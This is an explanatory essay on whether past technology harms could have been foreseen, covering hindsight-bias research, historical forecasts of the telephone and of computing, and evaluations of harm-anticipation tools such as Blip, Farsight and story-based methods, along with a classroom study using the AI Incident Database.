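None of this is visible in the ten case files. The same files, with the same 80%, are compatible with very different facts about the harmless projects:

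| Harmless projects with the feature | Harm rate with the feature | Harm rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 190 | 8 of 27 (29.6%) | 2 of 173 (1.2%) |
| 114 of 190 | 8 of 122 (6.6%) | 2 of 78 (2.6%) |
| 152 of 190 | 8 of 160 (5.0%) | 2 of 40 (5.0%) |
| 180 of 190 | 8 of 188 (4.3%) | 2 of 12 (16.7%) |

In the first row, the feature is a serious warning sign. In the third, it has no predictive value, and in the last, projects with the feature are safer than those without it. An investigator who has only the case files cannot tell which row is correct.

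Incident databases cannot supply harmless cases for comparison, although near misses such as the Therac-20's blown fuses help a little. To get such cases routinely, researchers would have to choose a group of projects before knowing their outcomes and follow all of them.

They would also have to look for harms that nobody had reported. Suppose that 8 of the 76 apparently harmless projects without the feature had caused slow, private harm. The true rate without the feature would then be 10 in 78, or 12.8%, almost twice the rate with it, and the university would have been reviewing the less risky projects first.

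## Could these harms have been foreseen at the time?

It is hard to judge fairly whether Facebook or the makers of Face2Face should have foreseen the harms that followed, because anyone who asks already knows about them. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know it happened. It can lead people to mistake an honest failure of foresight for negligence, and they rarely notice the bias in themselves.

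### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began studying hindsight judgment as a graduate student, according to Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*, after reading a complaint by the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl about colleagues who claimed to have known all along how a case would turn out.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes an experiment in which Israeli students read short passages about events they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their tactics. The British commanders were used to fighting on plains and learned caution only after several defeats.

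Fischhoff listed four possible outcomes. One group of students read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read a final sentence that reported one of the outcomes as fact, so he misled three of the four. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, in the light of the passage. The English-speaking students, about 20 to a group, gave these averages:

| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told that this outcome happened |
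|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who thought an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Their belief about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students who thought the British had won considered it important that the officers had learned caution, while students who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it much less weight.

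A higher estimate is not necessarily a mistake because, as Fischhoff acknowledged, learning who won a war can tell people something about who was likely to win it. He therefore asked another group to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates still rose by 9.2 points, not significantly less than the earlier rise. A further group guessed the answers of students who did not know the outcome, and overestimated them by 8.7 points. Knowing the outcome led the students to overestimate how well they and other people would have foreseen it.

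People even misremember their own predictions. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months later, they asked the same people to recall their answers. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence reports that 84% of participants showed this bias and that it was stronger after three to six months than after two weeks.

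Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful attempt with 890 participants in 2021 and failed ones in 2024 and 2025. The failures cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence, because Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers that discuss it, with evidence from medicine, law, sport and elections.

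### Why a warning is not enough

Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, tried to reduce the bias by telling people about it. He used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. One asked for Aladdin's nationality. People who had not seen the answers gave "Chinese", the correct answer, a probability of about 13%. People who had seen the answers thought they would have given it 32%.

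In the main test, people who had not seen the answers gave the correct ones an average probability of 53%. People who had seen them, and who tried to answer as if they had not, gave 62%. Another group gave 63%, even though Fischhoff had described hindsight bias to them, shown them an example, and suggested that they think of reasons why the wrong answer might have seemed right. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) also concludes from the work done since that warning people has no discernible effect.

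This matters when judging whether a company was careless. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), 76 Stanford students listened to evidence about a city with a new drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if the river threatened to flood. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

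Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before any flood, and 24% of them wanted to hire the operator. Others heard nearly identical evidence as jurors, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 58% of them found the city responsible. In a third group, a judge warned the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone, but 56% still found the city responsible.

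Part of the gap may exist because a trial, unlike a planning meeting, encourages people to assign blame. But the jurors also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which suggests hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in the studies that did reduce the bias, people had to state reasons for other outcomes, not just think about them.

Outcomes are still relevant when judging past decisions. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. If a company's products keep hurting people, that is some evidence about how it makes decisions. Roese and Vohs say it is sensible to use everything known today when planning future work, but unfair to use it when judging what somebody should have known years ago.

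### How hindsight weakens the lessons of history

Hindsight bias can lead readers to judge Microsoft or AECL unfairly, and Fischhoff (1980) argues in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* that it also makes readers learn less. When people explain a past event, they are also testing their beliefs about how the world works. An event that surprises them gives them a reason to change those beliefs. Hindsight bias removes the surprise, so they keep beliefs that the event should have led them to change.

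After the Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist told them about the typing speed. A programmer who reads about the case may think that any competent engineer would have tested the machine with a fast typist, and conclude that she would have caught the bug and need not change how she works. If she accepts that she would probably have missed it too, she has a much better reason to want a hardware interlock.

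Well-told case studies may make hindsight bias worse. Roese and Vohs report that people show more of it when a story gives a neat causal explanation, and that a surprising outcome can increase it once people have found a way to explain the outcome. A good case study has these qualities because its author has worked out what caused the harm and left out most of what turned out not to matter.

Tracing causes backwards is also much easier than predicting effects. Fischhoff borrows the historian Geoffrey Barraclough's example of Nazism, which scholars can trace back to many earlier writers but which nobody could have predicted by reading them. Similarly, a historian can trace deepfakes back to the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, but a reader who saw its blurry faces and handwritten digits in 2014 could have imagined many other outcomes.

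Fischhoff also advises readers to find out what problem people thought they were solving. Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 partly because of research on the effects of passively watching videos, and promoting conversation was a reasonable response. A reader who misses this will conclude only that Facebook was foolish, and won't learn to ask what other effects a sensible fix might have.

Fischhoff's main remedy is to recover what people knew and expected before the event. Readers can begin by arguing that things might have turned out differently, but he thinks this is probably not enough and that they should also look for original records, such as transcripts of the information that had reached the commanders at Pearl Harbor by seven o'clock on the morning of the attack. Douglas Freeman, a biographer of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, tried to avoid learning about later events while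 he wrote about each period. Fischhoff admired the idea but noted that Freeman presumably already knew the outcome of the Civil War.

People can judge their own past decisions better if they wrote down their reasons and expectations at the time. Fischhoff calls a well-preserved record "the best remedy to hindsight bias". There is less evidence for this remedy than for the bias itself. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* concludes only that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help".

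### Forecasting the telephone

In the 1970s, some researchers tried to reconstruct systematically what people had expected of older technologies. Congress had set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the effects of new technologies, but nobody knew how good such advice could be. In a *retrospective technology assessment*, researchers collect past predictions about an old technology and compare them with what happened. The National Science Foundation paid for several of these studies, including one on the transatlantic telegraph cable.

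The best-known study of past predictions about a technology is *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT. Pool and his students searched for predictions that inventors, businesspeople, journalists and others had made from 1876, when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, until around the Second World War. They grouped the predictions by subject, such as crime, cities and business, and compared them with the historical evidence.

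Some of the best forecasts came from people building the telephone business. In 1878, when most customers rented telephones in pairs to connect two places, Bell described to investors a network that would link homes, shops and offices through a central exchange, and eventually link cities. Theodore Vail, who ran the railway mail service, immediately saw the telephone's potential when Bell's father-in-law and backer, Gardiner Hubbard, showed him a pair. Vail later managed the company, according to History of Computer Communications' *Vail Joins the Bell Telephone Company*. Western Union, the leading telegraph company, refused to buy Bell's patent for $100,000, which *Lack of imagination can stifle progress* includes in a list of similar misjudgements.

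Pool thought that the best forecasters did well because they combined technical knowledge with market analysis. They asked what the telephone could do, who would pay for it, and how much. Forecasters need market analysis to rule out the many things that are possible but that nobody wants, and technical knowledge to see what is about to become cheap.

This method is sensible, but the telephone is a favourable case for testing it. Bell and Vail could make their own predictions come true. The telephone was also a huge success, so optimists were bound to look right. A study of a failed invention would probably find promoters who had analysed the market just as confidently. Pool was modest about forecasting. Etheredge (1997), in *What Next?*, recalls him saying that if three outcomes had probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, he would predict the third and also predict that he would be wrong.

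The telephone's social effects were harder to forecast than the growth of its network, partly because it had opposite effects. Pool argued that it helped companies pack their offices into skyscrapers, since they no longer needed messengers to carry every note up and down. He argued that it also helped people and businesses move to the suburbs.

Pool's method also works for foreseeing harms. If a face-synthesis researcher in 2016 had asked who would want a harmful use of the technology, that question would have led them to Reddit's forum for faked celebrity nudes, which no technical paper would have led them to.

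Retrospective assessment did not become a routine part of research. *On the future of technological forecasting and assessment* (Linstone, 2004) describes the 1970s to the 1990s as a period of disillusionment with the field, and Congress closed its assessment office in 1995. But people still collected old predictions. Pew Research Center (2005) and Elon University, for example, compiled predictions about the internet made between 1990 and 1995. A post on ibiblio, an online library, compares their collection to Pool's work and notes that its compilers started earlier in the life of their technology. This is an advantage because they could gather predictions before hindsight affected which ones people remembered.

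### Predicting machines and predicting their effects

Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts from 1967 are another good test, because they published the whole list in advance. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists judge each one. The computing forecasts had an 80% success rate, but the panel considered fewer than half of the full list to be both good and timely. That is a poor result for a list limited to innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought "very likely" by the end of the century.

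Those forecasts concerned inventions, not their social effects. The historian Jill Lepore read another set of forecasts, made in 1968 about 2018. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes her conclusion that most of the expected machines had arrived, but that most had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated". J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly predicted that people would send pictures and text and operate computers from a distance, on almost the scale of the telephone, but he added, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess". Lepore counted Pool among the more prescient contributors.

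Wise's study of earlier American predictions found the same pattern, and Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* reaches a similar conclusion about the record of predictions in general. One likely reason is that engineers can extend a trend in speed or cost, but a machine's effects depend on what millions of people decide to do with it.

### Three kinds of failure

Past harms fall roughly into three classes. Some were *not foreseeable*, because nobody had the information needed to predict them. Others were *foreseeable but not foreseen*, because the people responsible did not put the available information together. The rest were *foreseen but disregarded*, meaning that someone warned of them and those in charge did not act on the warning.

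Records from the time are the best protection against hindsight bias when sorting cases. A dated warning shows that somebody foresaw the harm. Anyone who calls a harm foreseeable without such a warning should be able to point to information that people could have looked up at the time, not just to reasoning that seems obvious now.

| Harm | Class | Evidence from the time |
|---|---|---|
| Windows costing blind people their jobs | Foreseen but disregarded | Gregg Vanderheiden raised the problem from 1985, and advocates later took it to Microsoft |
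| Visual CAPTCHAs locking out blind users | Foreseeable at first; disregarded by sites that adopted them unchanged after 2003 | A description that helps a screen reader also helps a spammer's program; the W3C published a warning in 2003 |
| Sexual deepfakes, as seen from 2016 | Foreseeable but apparently not foreseen by the researchers | People were already making such images by hand |
| When and how deepfakes would spread | Not foreseeable | It depended on one anonymous programmer and the hobbyists who copied him |
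| Angrier posts after Facebook's 2018 ranking change | Foreseeable at first; disregarded later | Online arguments had always attracted comments; BuzzFeed complained within months |
| Ranking making the whole country more polarised | Cannot be placed | Nobody has shown that it happened |

Several harms became easier to foresee over time, so whether a harm was foreseeable depends on the year in question. Facebook might plausibly have said in January 2018 that it had not expected angrier posts, but it could hardly have said so by 2020. Likewise, a designer who ignored Vanderheiden in 1985 had a better excuse than Microsoft did in 1994.

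The deepfake entry is the most open to hindsight bias. The evidence for it existed before the first deepfake, but there is no record of how a well-informed person in 2016 would have ranked sexual abuse against other likely misuses.

The last row of the table is a reminder that a harm has to be established before anyone can be blamed for missing it.

Each class has a different lesson. Telling researchers to think harder will not prevent unforeseeable harms. Collingridge's advice about tolerating error and keeping choices reversible suits these harms best. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who concluded from Pearl Harbor that our plans must work without certainty.

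Past cases are most useful when they involve harms that the researchers could have foreseen but did not. In these cases, the researchers had not thought to ask a question that someone else could have suggested, such as who was already trying to do the same thing with worse tools, or how a person who cannot see the screen would use the system. Readers can ask the same question about new work.

Better foresight would have changed little in cases where people foresaw a harm and disregarded it. Microsoft already knew about the harm to blind workers, and acted only after states threatened its contracts. The useful lesson from such cases is about who has the authority and the incentive to act. Teaching the Windows story as a failure of imagination will lead students to imagine more harms, when they should be asking how people respond to warnings.

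### Warnings that did not come true

Case studies make the people who gave warnings look wise, because authors rarely write about warnings of harms that never happened. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* points out that forecasters both predict things that don't happen and miss things that do. Predicted underwater cities were never built, while the success of mobile phones surprised even some of their promoters. Forecasts of harm also err in both of these ways.

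Some well-known warnings about computing missed the main problem. Pariser feared that feeds would filter out unpleasant news, and commentators on early deepfakes worried mainly about forged speeches. Anyone who acted on those warnings would have been poorly prepared for the political anger in feeds and the deepfake pornography that followed.

Researchers have also warned of harms from their own work that did not appear right away. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that generated text, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People did later use much stronger models for spam and propaganda, so the warning may have been early rather than wrong. It is very hard to show that the warning failed, because it gave no date.

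Some predicted harms don't happen because people act on the warnings. In the 1990s, programmers warned that software that stored years as two digits would break down on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little broke. The repairs clearly prevented some failures. But countries that had done much less work also had no serious trouble, so the more alarming predictions were probably exaggerated.

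Even a good warning will often look like a false alarm. Suppose that the chance of a flood at Kamin and Rachlinski's bridge was 15% a year. The city should then hire the operator, because spending $100,000 would prevent an average of $150,000 in damage. Yet there would be no flood in about 85 winters out of 100, and after each of those the money could reasonably seem wasted. Counting false alarms is therefore a poor way to judge warnings unless one also considers how much harm false alarms and missed dangers each do.

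Fischhoff makes a similar point about welfare offices. Any imperfect system will pay some people who are not entitled to money and refuse some who are, and an office that tries hard to prevent the first mistake will usually make more of the second. Nobody knows how often computing's critics have raised false alarms or missed real harms, because nobody has collected their warnings as Pool collected predictions about the telephone.

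## Do researchers name more possible harms after seeing past ones?

A collection of past harms could be an easy way to prompt researchers to ask questions they would otherwise miss. Someone who reads that blind users could not use one system, for example, may wonder who will be unable to use the next one. Pang and colleagues built Blip to test this idea. Earlier classroom work had found that real cases made students engage more with ethics, but nobody knew whether a catalogue of cases would help working researchers.

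### How Blip collects its cases

Blip takes its cases from MIT Technology Review, TechCrunch, The Verge and WIRED, four publications that often report on technology. Pang and colleagues began with social media, voice assistants and virtual reality. Their searches produced 42,405 articles, most of which had nothing to do with harm.

Blip filters the articles twice. First, a classifier trained on 1,500 hand-labelled titles removes articles whose titles don't suggest a harm. This left 26,628 articles. A language model, GPT-3.5, then classifies each remaining article by whether it discusses undesirable consequences for society. This left 2,616, about 6% of the original number. The model also writes a short summary of the harm in each article and assigns it to one of ten areas of life, such as health, politics or the economy. Users can shuffle or filter the summaries, which appear on cards that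 link to the original articles.

Pang and colleagues checked 50 summaries and judged 42 (84%) accurate. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 400 cards misdescribe their articles. One article about Google's translation tool warned that the tool might mistranslate people with strong accents, but the summary said that people would talk to their devices instead of each other. The instruction to the model probably encourages such errors, because the wording "the main undesirable consequence" implies that there is one.

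Blip was much worse at sorting, and put only 38% of 150 test articles in the area the researchers had chosen. Guessing would have been right about 10% of the time, and many harms fit more than one area. Someone browsing can still learn from a harm listed under the wrong heading, so these mistakes matter less than false summaries.

### Nine researchers, three lists

For their main test, Pang and colleagues recruited nine computing researchers, three for each technology, through personal connections and institutional Slack channels. Seven were doctoral students, and all had published at least one peer-reviewed paper on their technology. Each researcher listed the technology's undesirable consequences from memory, then added to the list by searching online, and finally by browsing Blip. They had up to 15 minutes for each stage, but everyone ran out of ideas sooner.

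| Stage | New harms listed (mean) | Areas of life covered (mean) | Minutes spent (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 6.11 | 4.11 | 7.52 |
| Web search | 3.88 | 2.78 | 8.23 |
| Blip | 7.00 | 5.00 | 10.52 |

These specialists added more harms using Blip than they had named from memory, even though they had already run out of their own ideas and searched the web.

The interviews suggest this is because people who search have to know what to search for, so they tend to find more of what they already had in mind. One participant had written more than five papers on social media and mental health. From memory, this person listed loneliness, frightening images and the effect of retouched photographs on teenage girls. The web search added depression and schizophrenia. The list extended to privacy, the economy, bots, free speech and personal relationships only after the participant used Blip.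 Another social media specialist had named 17 harms before opening Blip, but had "totally missed" that governments could censor people by deleting controversial topics.

Participants spent the most time on Blip, but that does not explain the whole difference, because they also added harms faster with Blip (about 0.7 a minute) than with web search (0.5). The rate from memory was highest, at about 0.8, which is unsurprising because the obvious harms come to mind quickly.

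The averages for areas of life mostly show that people listed more harms, since a longer list usually covers more areas. People covered about 0.7 areas for every harm they listed, whether they used memory, web search or Blip. The averages also don't show how many of Blip's five areas were new to each person, though the interviews indicate that some were.

### Whether Blip deserves the credit

All nine researchers used the three methods in the same order, with Blip last, which could have affected the result in either direction. By then they had already named the obvious harms, which left fewer new ones to find, but they had also had 15 minutes' practice at thinking about harm. No comparison group spent the final stage on something else, such as a bare list of Blip's ten headings, so the study cannot separate the effect of the cases from the effect of the headings. It also measured variety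 using those same ten headings, which participants saw only while using Blip.

The participants are another reason for caution. There were only nine, and some knew Pang and colleagues, so they may have tried harder with Blip, which they could guess the researchers had made. Two already worked on ethics-related topics. To score the answers, two of the researchers did count the distinct harms independently, with the three stages in random order to reduce bias towards Blip.

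The scoring rule is a bigger problem. Pang and colleagues accepted any harm that already existed or could reasonably happen, so a participant who copied a harm from a card got the same credit as one who worked out a harm that nobody had reported. This favours people with a source to consult over people without one. The comparison with web search is fairer, since people could copy from the web too. It shows that Blip was a better place to look up harms than a search engine, although a researcher today would probably ask a chatbot.

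Some participants did more than repeat the harms on the cards. One read a card about people relying on machines for tasks they could do themselves, and remembered deliberately changing their own speech so that a voice assistant would understand it, which is a different harm. Every participant made at least one connection of this kind, but Pang and colleagues did not separately count the harms that differed from those on the cards.

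### Why a longer list may not be a better forecast

The study cannot show whether Blip makes people's predictions more accurate, because participants made no predictions that anyone could check later. They listed harms of technologies already in use, without saying how likely each harm was or when it would happen.

Suppose a researcher lists six possible harms of a new system, and three of them happen. After browsing a catalogue of past harms, she lists 13, of which four happen. She has foreseen one more real harm, but the share of her predictions that came true has fallen from 50% to 31%. A study that only counts the harms listed would record a gain of seven, however many of the additions came true.

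When listing harms from memory, participants in Blip's study mentioned the social media "echo chamber". This would have counted as reasonable under the scoring rule, although Nyhan and colleagues' study of Facebook gave the idea little support. A popular belief about a harm can earn a point whether or not the evidence supports it. Blip may even encourage such answers, because it collects what journalists have said about technology without checking whether they were right.

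### Six researchers and their own projects

A second study tested whether Blip helps people think about their own work. The six participants were doctoral students in fields including robotics, computer vision and computational biology. Pang and colleagues added articles on each student's field to Blip, then asked the students to bookmark every undesirable consequence they found relevant to their current project. The students spent about 13 minutes on this and bookmarked 7.67 items on average.

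Some of the connections were useful. One student was building a component that adapts a model to its user's preferences, and had not thought it could have bad effects. A card about voice assistants suggested that too much personalisation might make people less creative, and the student said, "Maybe we should think more about this feature." The card was about a different technology, so the student had to work out how the warning might apply.

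Other bookmarks were more like the results of a literature search. A student developing a wearable heart monitor saved a summary about wrist devices being less accurate when the wearer moves. This is useful, but it is a documented limitation of the same kind of device, and a good review of earlier work should have found it.

In the survey afterwards, three of the six students agreed that Blip gave them new perspectives on their project, and four that it was useful for considering the project's consequences. All six thought it would be useful to other people in their field. Nobody did the task without Blip, so the study does not show how many of these harms the students would have thought of on their own. Bookmarking an item also takes less thought than explaining how one's own system could cause the harm.

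### Testing people after they put the tool away

Researchers can avoid the copying problem by taking the examples away and giving people a new task. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) did this with *Farsight*, a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions, or prompts, for a language model. Farsight compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database and shows headlines about similar incidents. It also uses a language model to suggest ways people might use the application, with a possible harm for each. In the full version, users can also build a diagram that links uses to the people affected, and then to harms. Farsight Lite leaves out the diagram.

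The 42 participants worked at Google. Each first listed the harms of an email summariser without help. For the second task, listing the harms of software that detects toxic comments, Wang and colleagues randomly gave 14 people Farsight, 14 Farsight Lite, and 14 a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a list of 20 kinds of harm. Finally, all the participants listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

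On the final task, people who had used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms than at the start, those who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide named 0.14 fewer. This is stronger evidence than anything in the Blip studies that people's thinking changed, because nobody could copy the answers from a screen, and the guide group's result shows that practice alone did not produce the gain. That result also suggests that Blip's headings would not have been enough without the cases, though the guide was demanding and may have tired people out. However, the final task's article summariser is a lot like an email summariser, and people did the task minutes after using the tool, so the gain does not show that they would do better a month later on something unfamiliar.

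Wang and colleagues also tried to measure the answers' quality. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the study's authors, rated all 989 harms that participants listed. Three raters judged how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which tool the participant had used. The average ratings did not change significantly after people used Farsight, so they seem to have listed more harms of about the same quality.

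That conclusion is weak because the raters, though experienced, barely agreed with each other, so their average opinion is a poor substitute for observing what happens. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

Past cases may also have contributed little to Farsight's success. Participants rated the panel of real incidents lower than the tool's other features. Some said the incidents were not very relevant to their prompts, or that they would have to read outside articles to benefit. For participants working on the toxicity detector, the panel often showed a report about bias in software that classifies text as positive or negative. Some saw at once that their own software could be biased in the same way, but others passed over it.

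Participants instead often credited the order in which Farsight presents uses, then the people affected, then the harms. Before using it, most began with technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more began by asking who would use the software and for what. One called this order "the framework that I'll use in the future". Both versions of Farsight included the incident panel, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without the panel.

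### Invented stories about healthcare

Other tools don't use past cases. According to *RiskLens* (2026), AHA!, which Buçinca and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to invent examples of how a planned AI system might harm different groups of people. Wang and colleagues note that its developers evaluated it through interviews with responsible AI researchers, so the evaluation is weaker evidence about whether ordinary developers name more harms.

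Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, an experiment with invented stories. They randomly divided 45 people into three groups of 15. Everyone heard a short tutorial and then described at least two good and two bad ways people might use a healthcare AI system. One group went straight to the task. Another first read two invented stories about a system, one showing a benefit and one a harm. The third first discussed such stories for about 15 minutes with experts simulated by a language model.

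In one example story, MoodCapture estimates a student's risk of depression from her face during a video call with a therapist. She has learned to hide her distress by smiling, so the system gives her a low score. The therapist trusts the score, skips the questions about suicide and offers advice on managing her time.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the harms people named by kind and calculated the *entropy* of each group's answers. Entropy is zero when all the answers are of one kind and rises as they spread more evenly over more kinds.

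| Group | Harms named | Kinds of harm | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 62 | 7 | 2.329 |
| Story alone | 69 | 10 | 2.927 |
| Story with discussion | 68 | 17 | 3.701 |

These entropies are what one would get from answers spread evenly over about 5, 7.6 and 13 kinds of harm. The groups named similar numbers of harms, between four and five per person, so the stories did little to lengthen the lists, but they changed the kinds of harm people named. Damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy together made up 79% of the answers without a story, but only 43% after a story and discussion.

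A wider range of harms is arguably a better result than a longer list, since a team that names five privacy problems may still miss every other kind of harm. But this result depends on few answers. Seven kinds of harm appeared only in the discussion group, in a total of 15 answers, and three of the seven appeared in only one answer each. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44), so sorting a few answers differently could noticeably change the totals.

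Zhao and colleagues report that the differences in entropy are highly significant, but their test statistics are in the hundreds, which is not believable for a study of 45 people. Their method seems to have counted computer-generated resamples of the same answers as new evidence. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

The discussion's contribution is also unclear, because the simulated experts asked "what if" questions and offered hints, and may have suggested some of the harms that participants wrote down. This group's sessions were also longer, at 45 to 55 minutes compared with 30 to 45 for people who saw no story. Zhao and colleagues say they measured the breadth of the harms, not whether they were correct, severe or possible to act on.

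### Stories designed to stick

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), argue that well-known cases can make people less likely to consider harms from their own work. They spent about 22 hours observing meetings at a technology organisation, where many data scientists dismissed questions about harm. One replied immediately that there were no such concerns for the project. Nahar and colleagues suspect that years of news stories about race and gender bias had led people to think responsible AI did not apply to systems without an obvious connection to either.

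Nahar and colleagues tried to help practitioners foresee harms with "sticky stories", which a language model writes about the reader's own system. In one, an AI system schedules lift repairs by how much each lift is used. It gives low priority to a lift that only one disabled employee needs, and he gets trapped inside during the annual shareholders' meeting. The researchers compared these stories with plainer invented ones in a study of 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. People who saw the sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying harms and added five times as many new categories of harm.

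These are large effects on people who are hard to interest, whereas volunteers for a study like Blip's may already care about the subject. The extra time people spent probably explains much of the difference in harms named, but the purpose was to get them to spend more time. Both sets of stories were invented, so the experiment does not show that invented stories work better than real ones. The claim that practitioners have stopped listening to real cases is based on observations at one organisation.

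Sticky stories may also make people's forecasts less accurate. The software requests less typical stories, samples from the most unusual groups of them, and picks the two with the most serious harm. In the lift story, the employee's complaint goes viral, investigators arrive, and dozens of other buildings turn out to have the same fault. Each extra event makes the story more memorable but less likely to happen exactly as told. The story gives readers good reason to check whether the system works for disabled users, but not to expect a scandal on this scale.

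### Whether it matters that a case is real

None of these experiments directly compares real cases with invented ones. Blip uses real cases, Farsight uses both, and the experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Nahar and colleagues use only invented ones. Together they suggest that concrete examples help people name more harms, or more kinds of harm, but not that the examples need to be real.

Invented examples have practical advantages. A model can write one about the exact system someone is building, which avoids the complaint that Farsight's incidents were not relevant. A model can also describe slow, private harms that rarely reach the press, and harms from technologies too new to have a record of past harms.

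But a real case, unlike an invented one, is evidence that a harm is possible. The Therac-25 accidents prove that a typing correction can lead to a fatal overdose, though not how common such harm is. A programmer could dismiss an invented story about the same failure as far-fetched. Readers can also investigate a real case further. They can learn, for example, that the Therac-20 had the same bug but hurt nobody because of its hardware. If they asked about an invented machine, the model would have to make up the answer.

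Real cases also include events that few people would think to make up. Without detailed guidance, language models tend to repeat familiar plots. Nahar and colleagues found that simple prompts often produced generic stories about race and gender, so their software uses eight steps. The stories a model invents presumably also depend on the real cases in its training data, so people still need to record them.

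These advantages matter more for judging a possible harm than for thinking of it. If the aim is only a longer or more varied list, invented examples may well help as much as real ones, and they are easier to fit to a project. But someone then has to decide which items deserve attention, and they can compare those items with real cases whose causes are known. Some newer tools provide both invented and real examples. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) uses a language model to suggest specific risks and has a separate feature that searches the web for related incidents.

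It would not be difficult to test whether real cases help people name more harms than invented ones do. Researchers could match real cases with invented ones of the same length and relevance, then have people read one set or the other and list the possible harms of an unfamiliar system. They could also give everyone a real case but tell only half of them that it had happened. If both halves produced similar lists, knowing that a case was real would add little to the range of harms people name, and the argument for studying history would have to rest on whether it makes their predictions more accurate or leads them to act.

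## Does teaching with past cases improve students' foresight?

Participants in the Blip and Farsight studies used those tools only briefly, but a teacher may have students for a whole term, long enough to explain why a harm happened and have them practise on new examples. Many computing courses already use real cases, but few researchers have checked whether the students get better at foreseeing harm. Evaluators in computing mostly ask students about their attitudes. Psychologists studying ethics training have run the most relevant experiments on forecasting, though most of their participants were not technologists.

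### Eighty minutes with the AI Incident Database

In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) tried out the database in a graduate elective on AI and society at Carnegie Mellon University. The course was for students who had already studied machine learning, and almost three-quarters of the participants had no previous training in AI ethics.

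The class lasted 80 minutes. Each student received a different page of ten incidents, so that they would not all read the newest ones. They each picked an incident that caught their attention and wrote down who was responsible, who might have been harmed and what anyone had done about it. Teams of four then looked for a recent incident that was missing from the database and submitted a report on it. The session ended with a discussion of the database's limitations.

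Of the 36 students who took part, 30 answered questionnaires both before the class and in the three days after it. Two-thirds said the database had made them more motivated to take the course, and the rest said it had made no difference. Before the class, students most often chose fairness or safety as the most urgent value in AI. Afterwards, more chose safety or accountability, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency.

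The changes were small, and so was the class. Only six of the 30 students chose accountability afterwards, and five of those six had previous ethics training. The study had no control group, so the class discussion may have changed students' minds as much as the database did. Two of the three researchers also taught the course, and students may have wanted to please them. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge all this and warn against generalising from their results.

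They tentatively suggest that the change happened because students read about many systems that were unsafe or did not work, such as self-driving cars that crashed, and saw that few of the people responsible had faced serious consequences. If that is right, the contents of the database shaped the students' priorities. This is a little worrying, because a class that learned about harm only from such a database would read a lot about car crashes and very little about children's compulsive phone use.

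Feffer and colleagues did not ask students to name the possible harms of an unfamiliar system, so nobody knows whether the class made students' predictions broader or more accurate. They also did not follow the students into later projects to see whether the students worked differently. The researchers wanted to raise awareness, which they regard as a first step towards helping students imagine harms.

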